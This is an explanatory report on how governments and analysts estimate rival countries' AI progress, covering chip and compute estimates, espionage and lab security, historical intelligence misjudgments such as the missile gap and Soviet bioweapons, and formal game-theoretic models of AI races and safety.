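Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, often legally, and the smuggling figures leave these out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government should make cloud companies identify their customers, and expresses the hope that Washington already has a better estimate in secret.

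### Interception and human sources

A government that breaks into a company's network can read about plans directly. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and reported by The New York Times and Der Spiegel in 2014, showed that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had entered the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and monitored its executives' communications. The agency wanted to know, among other things, whether Huawei was working with the Chinese military.

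Encryption makes interception harder, but perhaps not for ever. Spy agencies can store messages they can't yet read and wait for better ways to decrypt them. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the NSA warned in December 2026 that discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, although US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

A human source can explain what a message means, and may know about a site or project that no satellite has found. But sources are hard to replace. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. In 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin encouraging Chinese officials to contact it. The agency is unlikely to disclose whether any AI researchers did so.

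### Tests of a rival's models

Chinese developers make some of this work unnecessary by publishing the weights of many of their best models. American testers can run these models on their own machines for as long as they like without the developer knowing what they ask.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. It found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software-engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Researchers often convert such differences into months by working out how long ago the leading American models reached the best Chinese model's current score.

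Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap varies by task. A model that China's Zhipu AI released in June matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security bugs in some tests but did worse at other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*.

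These comparisons leave out unreleased models. The leading American labs have stronger models than those they sell, so their real lead is probably longer than three months, though Chinese developers may be holding models back too. Even an accurate figure would describe only finished models, and governments also want to know about the next ones. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many American officials in January 2025, even though they had open access to the company's earlier models.

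### Who does the watching

In the United States, the CIA recruits human sources, the NSA intercepts communications and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies satellite images. The Commerce Department enforces the chip controls and runs CAISI. In July 2025 the White House told CAISI to assess rival countries' AI systems and the state of international competition.

Congress requires some of this work by law. The Pentagon must report every year on China's military, and the defence law for fiscal year 2026 told it to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose job includes following adversaries' progress towards AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that if the government ever takes over AGI development, it should have a dedicated division to track rivals' progress and plan for crises.

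Private groups publish much of what outsiders know. SemiAnalysis sells its estimates of data-centre construction to companies, while Epoch AI releases its own for free, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps AI data centres in China from open sources. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford, served on a task force that in 2021 criticised American spy agencies for using too little of this material. In Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that analysts should start with public information and then see how secret intelligence fits with it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the agencies have followed that advice.

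Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told The Washington Times (2025) that export controls push Chinese engineers towards solutions that American labs, with fewer constraints, may not have tried. An analyst who looks only for the American approach of using huge clusters of the newest chips could miss a rival that is succeeding in another way.

Far less is public about how China watches American AI. China's main civilian spy agency is the Ministry of State Security, whose head, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advances in AI directly threatened the country's political security. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* reports a European agency's estimate that the Chinese state has about 600,000 people working on intelligence and security. Many of them presumably watch people inside China, so the estimate is a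 poor guide to how many study American AI labs. Western officials say China's methods include hacking, seduction, investment in strategic companies and funding for academic research.

Some recent suspicions remain unproven. Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a business associate, who US officials suspect was working with Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe that the affair compromised national security, and it has started an investigation.

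The clearest official accusation concerns distillation. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency jointly warned that Chinese developers were making "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China again rejected the accusation.

### How well American labs protect their secrets

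An American intelligence agency can download a Chinese model, but it would take a great risk to place a source inside the company that made it. A Chinese agency cannot download the best American models, but the labs that make them hire from all over the world and do much less vetting than a weapons laboratory would. China therefore has more to gain from theft than the United States, and probably a better chance of succeeding.

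RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, set out five security levels for judging how well a developer could resist such a theft. Each level describes the kind of attacker that the defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
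| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below. If so, they could withstand most criminals but probably not a determined effort by China. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify its report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

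Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its defences were not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. Anthropic now says protecting the strongest models will take more investment and help from the government. OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection.

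Rosen says that better security would require the companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive work. These measures would make it harder for researchers to share ideas and run experiments, and a lab that adopted them alone might fall behind its competitors.

### Are there Chinese spies in the labs?

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said in an October 2026 interview that China already had spies in both companies. He had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he answered "90%" when the interviewer asked how sure he was.

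Coxon provided no evidence for the claim, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*. Paul Triolo, an expert on China's technology policy, called it irresponsible. His criticism doesn't show that the labs are free of spies, which an outsider would find almost impossible to establish.

Coxon can describe first-hand how easy it would be for a spy to get into the companies. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026), he said that they don't run background checks on people working on what could be a "superweapon" technology, and that colleagues talked about spies, sometimes as a joke. But a researcher wouldn't normally see the results of a search for spies. He also wants AI development to slow down, and an American lead looks less valuable if China can steal it at any time.

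He could well be right. A jury has already convicted a Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, and the leading labs are more attractive targets now than Google was then. But this evidence can't justify a figure as precise as 90%.

Careless talk about spies could also do harm. According to figures from the think tank MacroPolo, cited in Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States are from China and 37% are American. Coxon named nobody and said he did not want a witch hunt, but he expects the labs to face a ban on hiring Chinese citizens. The United States has driven away talent this way before. In 1955 it deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen after years of unproven suspicion, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

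### The atomic spies

A few spies can do a lot of damage. Fewer than one in a thousand people who worked on the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, spied for the Soviet Union, but together they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

The spies told Soviet leaders what the Americans were doing, so Stalin already knew about the bomb when President Truman hinted at a powerful new weapon in July 1945. The spies also gave the Soviet Union the means to build one. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Because the two accounts agreed, Soviet scientists could be more confident that the design was not an American trick.

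The design was especially useful because the Western allies had bought up much of the world's best uranium ore. With the poorer ore that remained, the Soviet Union could make plutonium more easily than enough enriched uranium for a simpler bomb. It tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb programme. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a saving of two to three years. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated the saving at eighteen months or more. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may not have saved any time, although the data spared them a great deal of uncertainty.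 Some saving still seems likely, since checking a working design is usually quicker than inventing one.

The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could use what its spies had sent. A country that stole a model's weights could use them much sooner, but it could soon fall behind again without the methods and people that produced the model.

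## How often have states misread a rival's technology programme?

Some states have badly misjudged what a rival was building. States rarely have sources as good as the Manhattan Project workers who told Soviet leaders about it. Four well-known cases show how such mistakes happen: the German atomic bomb, the missile gap, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1. These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because historians and journalists pick out the worst mistakes and agencies keep most routine estimates secret.

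*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), a systematic study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, gives a more favourable picture of the agencies. They compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts with what later happened. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was sounding less sure than they should have. But Mandel and Barnes could only score forecasts whose outcomes became known, and a state that hides a laboratory may keep the outcome secret for decades.

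### The German atomic bomb

Physicists who had fled Europe, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and in 1939 Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

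Compton had seen no intelligence about German work, but he assumed that German scientists were as able as American ones and would reach the same conclusions. They did understand the same physics at about the same time. But in 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and that anyone else was very unlikely to succeed. Each side had wrongly assumed that the other would judge the difficulty as it did.

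American secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. According to the Nuclear Museum, military intelligence officers could not be told anything about atomic energy, so they could not analyse German progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up his own intelligence group in late 1943. By the end of that year the British, who had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. They could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, far too easily for someone working on a secret bomb, and they saw no sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would need. Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

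The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that moved into German sites with the Allied armies, found stronger evidence. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured documents and other evidence that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Years later he called the Strasbourg documents "irrefutable", in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal*. He was less sure at the time, according to Wellerstein, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the German laboratories and scientists in spring 1945.

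By then the answer made little difference to the project. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he spoke of the race in the past tense, but the work continued. When scientists at Los Alamos realised that Germany was no longer the target, only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

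Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes the remark as evidence that uncertainty about Germany pushed the Americans to put speed ahead of safety. Fear of a German bomb did help to start the Manhattan Project and then to speed it up. But better intelligence in 1944 came too late to stop the project, because by then it had a huge budget, thousands of staff and another possible target.

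### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a difference they called the missile gap. American intelligence agencies' joint estimates of the Soviet force changed enormously in less than four years.

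| Date of estimate | Date it applied to | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the mistake in a secret 1968 study, which survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). American analysts could monitor Soviet test flights, so they knew a good deal about the missile's range and reliability, but they had almost no evidence of how many missiles the factories were making or where the army was putting them. Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimates, admitted in a February 1961 draft briefing that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers, but wrote that the threat was so serious that "we do not have the option".

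The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, supplied some misleading evidence himself. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun. CIA analysts accepted the mass-production claim as fact in a paper that June, according to a history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

The armed services drew different conclusions from the same limited evidence. In 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. A large Soviet force would have strengthened the Air Force's claim to money for its own missiles and bombers, and the Army and Navy were competing for the same budget. Self-interest may well explain why the services disagreed, but not why even the lowest estimate was much too high.

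Better photographs settled most of the argument. U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had grounded them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because of the diplomatic risks. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography than all the U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

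In a September estimate, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their bulky first missiles and wait for a better model. Test flights had shown that the missile worked, and American analysts had wrongly inferred that the Soviet Union would build it in large numbers. Even the new figure was too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number of Soviet missiles in 1961 at 4, compared with 40 American missiles.

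The Air Force still disagreed and said there were about 50 launchers, partly because "the USSR's current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". That is weak evidence, since a country bluffing about its missiles will also behave aggressively. The agencies had done much better on shorter-range missiles. The new information strongly supported their earlier estimate of that force, which they now put at 250 to 300 launchers, most within range of Europe.

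After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and by 1965 it had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who use the episode to illustrate a formal model of technology races, attribute the build-up to the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. That belief can explain only part of the build-up, because most of the missiles were produced after September 1961, when American officials already knew that the United States was ahead.

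### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of activity at any of its sites.

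Western governments paid little attention. Davis recalls that they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the convention, while experts moved to other jobs or retired. Nixon's decision had also left the impression that biological weapons did not work very well. In 1979 a senior British official still called the threat "nebulous".

Some American analysts were closer to the truth. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies concluded that a military laboratory had accidentally released the germs. The U.S. State Department's 1980 *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* reported a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department itself dissented because it thought the evidence did not show current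 production.

Four years later the agencies judged that the Soviet Union was using genetic engineering to develop new weapons (CIA, *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications*, 1984). They warned that even on-site inspectors might miss banned work, because the same research can produce medicines. Davis says that experts persuaded Western governments of the programme's importance only between 1989 and 1991. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in 1989 and could describe the programme from the inside.

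The West underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole but exaggerated parts of it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) listed mycotoxins (poisons made by fungi) among the agents the Soviet Union had developed as weapons. In a presentation published by the University of Maryland (CISSM, 2013), Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, denies that it ever produced mycotoxins. He also rejects the claim, which Davis repeats, that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles armed with plague.

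The KGB falsely told Soviet scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, and said that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) draws on interviews that he and Leitenberg held with people who had worked in the secret laboratories. All of them had to attend KGB briefings where this claim was made, and some thought it was crude propaganda. Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme was over but did not necessarily tell decision-makers. As late as May 1990, a senior official repeated the claim about the American programme in a memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev.

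The United States had encouraged this belief. From about 1965, the FBI and the Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they also spread a false story that the United States was secretly keeping its programme, and the deception continued until mid-1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

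The link between the American deception and the Soviet programme is uncertain. Leitenberg found no mention of the deception in the available Politburo documents, and none of his informants had heard of it. Some of the programme's supporters also had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential Soviet biochemist, wanted money for modern genetics and reportedly said that the party would pay for a weapon but not for ten new drugs. Fear of American cheating may have persuaded some officials to support the programme and given others an excuse.

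### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Many American officials and investors had thought Chinese developers were further behind. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, partly because investors feared AI would need fewer chips than expected. Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said America's intelligence agencies were "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He also said they were doing a "crappy job" of following China's progress and had got inside few Chinese technology companies.

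The public does not know whether any agency had warned that such a model was coming. Warner's committee receives secret briefings, so he would probably have heard about a prominent warning. But analysts might have written a warning that senior officials ignored, as happened to some warnings about Soviet biological weapons. His remark is good evidence that Washington was surprised, but weaker evidence that every analyst was.

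Part of it was predictable from public information. DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical paper. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was roughly in line with existing trends. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, and cost a good deal less.

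Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. His argument about costs is still plausible, but it explains only part of the surprise. A trend in costs can suggest when somebody will be able to build a cheap, capable model, but not which company, or even which country, will do it first.

Some people then made the opposite mistake. News reports often gave $5.6 million as the cost of DeepSeek's breakthrough, but that was the company's figure for the final training run of V3, and its paper stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The reports could easily have led readers who had underestimated DeepSeek at the start of January to overestimate it by the end of the month.

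### Why the estimates went wrong

Rivals hid their work in the three older cases, but secrecy at home also made that work harder to judge. Groves's security rules kept American intelligence officers from learning what a bomb project would look like. The FBI's false stories about biological weapons reached Moscow for years before anyone told the CIA, whose analysts were trying to work out what the Soviet Union believed. AI developers and governments could repeat this mistake if they keep their most advanced work from the people who assess rivals' programmes.

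DeepSeek published a great deal, so secrecy is a poor explanation for that surprise. Officials may have had too much faith in the American lead or in the chip controls.

Bluffing can backfire. Khrushchev seems to have hoped to frighten the United States into giving way to his demands, but it built more missiles instead. If the American deception had any effect, it probably encouraged the Soviet Union to make more anthrax. An AI company that tries to impress investors by exaggerating what an unreleased model can do takes a similar risk, because its competitors may believe the claims.

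States also misread rivals because they assume a rival thinks as they do, a habit intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. Compton expected the Germans to choose a crash programme because he would have chosen one. According to Davis, Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up a working weapon. An American official who thinks AGI will decide the future may likewise assume that China's leaders are rushing to build it, whatever they say in public.

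Many of the people who described these threats stood to gain from them. Compton's warning supported his case for expanding his own project. Zilinskas reports that Soviet military intelligence often gave generals vastly exaggerated figures for American strength, which helped them win money for new weapons. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove a claim is false. The Defense Intelligence Agency worked for a department that wanted a larger budget, and it was right that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention.

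Groves and the missile analysts also had an understandable reason to lean towards the higher estimate, because missing a real bomb or missile force could have been catastrophic. They refused to treat a lack of evidence as evidence that the threat was small. This makes sense for a single decision, but when both sides keep doing it, they worsen the security dilemma. An essay in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* notes that American analysts overlooked how the United States' own reactions could change the Soviet threat, partly because they tended to see Soviet aims as mainly, or even entirely, offensive.

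## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, found that disaster became more likely as teams learned more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. The missile gap and the fear of a German bomb suggest the opposite, that races get worse when rivals misjudge each other and better information should make them safer. Later models show that the 2013 result holds mainly in races where luck matters little, and it concerns only knowledge of what a rival is able to do.

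### The basic race

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and an upper limit, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

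The limit μ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one unit of performance. If μ is 3, that unit equals a third of the range of capability. If μ is 0.5, a completely reckless team beats a completely careful one, however skilled the careful one is.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

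Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone, in three situations. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the no-information case was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

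### A worked example

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 3, and the teams are bitter rivals with an enmity of 0.9.

Suppose two teams have no information and both plan to be completely safe. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/3, or about 0.0033. Winning instead of the rival is worth 0.9 to it, so it would gain about 0.003. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it would now run an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, so it would lose 0.005 on average. The loss is larger than the gain, so both teams stay completely safe and the risk of disaster is zero. In general, the gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2η), and teams choose complete safety whenever that value is 1 or more.

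With private information, a weak team knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. If it cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its expected loss is εx/μ, because there is a probability x/μ that its rival is weaker and it would have won anyway. The benefit depends on how likely the cut is to let it overtake a stronger rival.

If rivals follow the rule s = x/(1+η), stronger teams use part of their advantage for safety, so each extra unit of capability adds only η/(1+η) to performance. The cut in safety therefore overtakes any rival whose capability is higher by up to ε(1+η)/η. The chance of meeting such a rival is that capability gap divided by μ, and beating it is worth ηs, so the expected benefit is εs(1+η)/μ. This equals the expected loss from the cut exactly when s = x/(1+η), so a team facing a rival that follows the rule does best to follow it too.

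In the example, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety of about 0.53, and a team with 1.9 or more takes every precaution. The stronger team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if both teams are below 1.9. This happens in (1.9/3)², or 40%, of races, and the winner's average risk in those races is one third. The overall risk is (1+η)²/(3μ²), or 13%.

With public information, both teams can see the gap d between them. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win by setting its own safety just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1−η)s. The laggard is therefore willing to lose if s is at most d/η, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if d is at least η.

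With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is only one third. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to about 0.03, for an expected payoff of 0.03. It expects the same payoff from letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try.

Small gaps are more common than large ones. A gap of d has probability density 2(μ−d)/μ². Multiplying this by the leader's risk, 1 − d/η, and integrating over gaps from 0 to η gives an average risk of η/μ − η²/(3μ²), or 27%. In 51% of races, the gap is small enough to endanger everyone, and the average risk in those races is 53%.

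Public information therefore doubles the risk in this example, but other settings give different results.

| Teams | μ | Enmity (η) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 | 33% | 46% | 51% |

(When μ is below 1+η, every team cuts safety under private information, and the two-team risk becomes 1 − 2μ/(3(1+η)).)

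Public information compares worst with private information when skill matters a great deal. Under private information, a reckless winner is possible only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of μ. Under public information, the teams only have to be close in skill, and the chance of that falls more slowly. But when enmity is lower and skill matters less, as in the fourth row, public information is safer than private. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in their text, although they write without qualification in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know.

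### Adding luck

The best team always wins in that model, but real research involves a good deal of luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same set-up for two states and add a decisiveness parameter, m, which sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The leader's chance is 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)). If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. The worked example assumed that m was infinite.

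Luck makes recklessness less attractive, because a state that cuts corners may lose anyway. When two rivals know they are exactly equal, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, where m is larger when luck matters less. The added risk lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2, so both settle on a safety level of 2/(ηm), where η is their enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, they stay completely safe until m reaches about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20.

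Learning about a rival can therefore make a state more or less careful. If the two learn they are far apart, the leader can be careful and the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. If they learn they are close, both may cut safety to get ahead. In the paper's main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private when m is below about 6 and riskier above that.

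This is because luck affects the two kinds of risk differently. Under public information, the danger comes from near-ties, where even a little more luck makes cutting corners much less rewarding. Under private information, the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they fear they are behind, and these states change their behaviour more slowly as luck increases.

Passing the threshold of 6 doesn't necessarily make openness much more dangerous. At the settings in that illustration, both risks approach 49% as decisiveness grows without limit (third row of the table), so the difference between them shrinks toward zero. The difference remains large in the worked example, where skill matters more.

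In both papers, having no information is at least as safe as having private information. But a developer can hardly avoid learning about its own models, so the practical choice is whether rivals should also learn about each other's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical races. Their example of close rivals with public information is the space race. After Sputnik, the United States sped up its delayed satellite project, failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded in January 1958. Their example of a capable state that kept its progress private is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The Americans learned from Sputnik that they had underestimated the Soviet programme, which is different from learning that a race is level.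 South Africa may have avoided a race because it had no close competitor.

### More rivals, desperate laggards and false signals

Adding competitors can matter more than adding information. In the last row of the table, five teams face a 46% risk even if each keeps its capability private, compared with 27% for two teams that know everything. The exception is when information is private and skill matters a great deal, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms in markets above a critical size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

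The basic model also treats a team that is far behind as harmless, since it assumes only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard is willing to risk using it while still behind. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

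Between bitter enemies, news that the gap has closed is bad if the main danger is two equal rivals cutting corners on safety to finish first, but good if it is a desperate laggard deploying an AI system it doesn't understand. An official who receives such news needs to know what the laggard could have done while it was behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. Overall risk rises as the loser's share of responsibility grows, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Stafford and colleagues find that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, research to make those technologies safer may achieve little or even backfire, because states become more willing to use them.

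All these calculations assume that public information is accurate and that everyone believes it, but rivals have reasons to distort it. In the worked example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead would like the laggard to think the gap was 0.9, because the laggard would then give up and the leader could choose complete safety. The laggard would also like the gap to look bigger, so that the leader relaxes and becomes easier to overtake. Each should therefore distrust what the other says about itself. Spying may avoid this problem, but it can also leave one side knowing both capabilities while the other knows only its own, a case that neither paper covers.

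Another assumption in the models is that every unit of safety takes away a unit of performance. That is reasonable for a month of testing before a release, but less so for research that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably, which can both prevent accidents and make the product more useful. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that the top labs published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They attribute this to uncertainty about how research will turn out. Another explanation is that some safety work also improves performance.

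### Learning whether a rival is slowing down

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once, so it can't slow down, watch what its rival does and then decide whether to continue. Information about a rival's conduct is much more valuable when a side can do this.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance a technology until they choose to stop permanently. Each advance by the leading firm adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows the other will notice and stop too.

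If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground and the danger continues, because the other keeps advancing. Racing for ever can then be an equilibrium, even though it is certain to end in disaster and each firm would prefer to stop if the other did.

Faster detection doesn't always make a race safer, though. A firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection means that a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. The equilibrium in which both stop at once can therefore disappear as detection improves and return only when detection becomes very fast.

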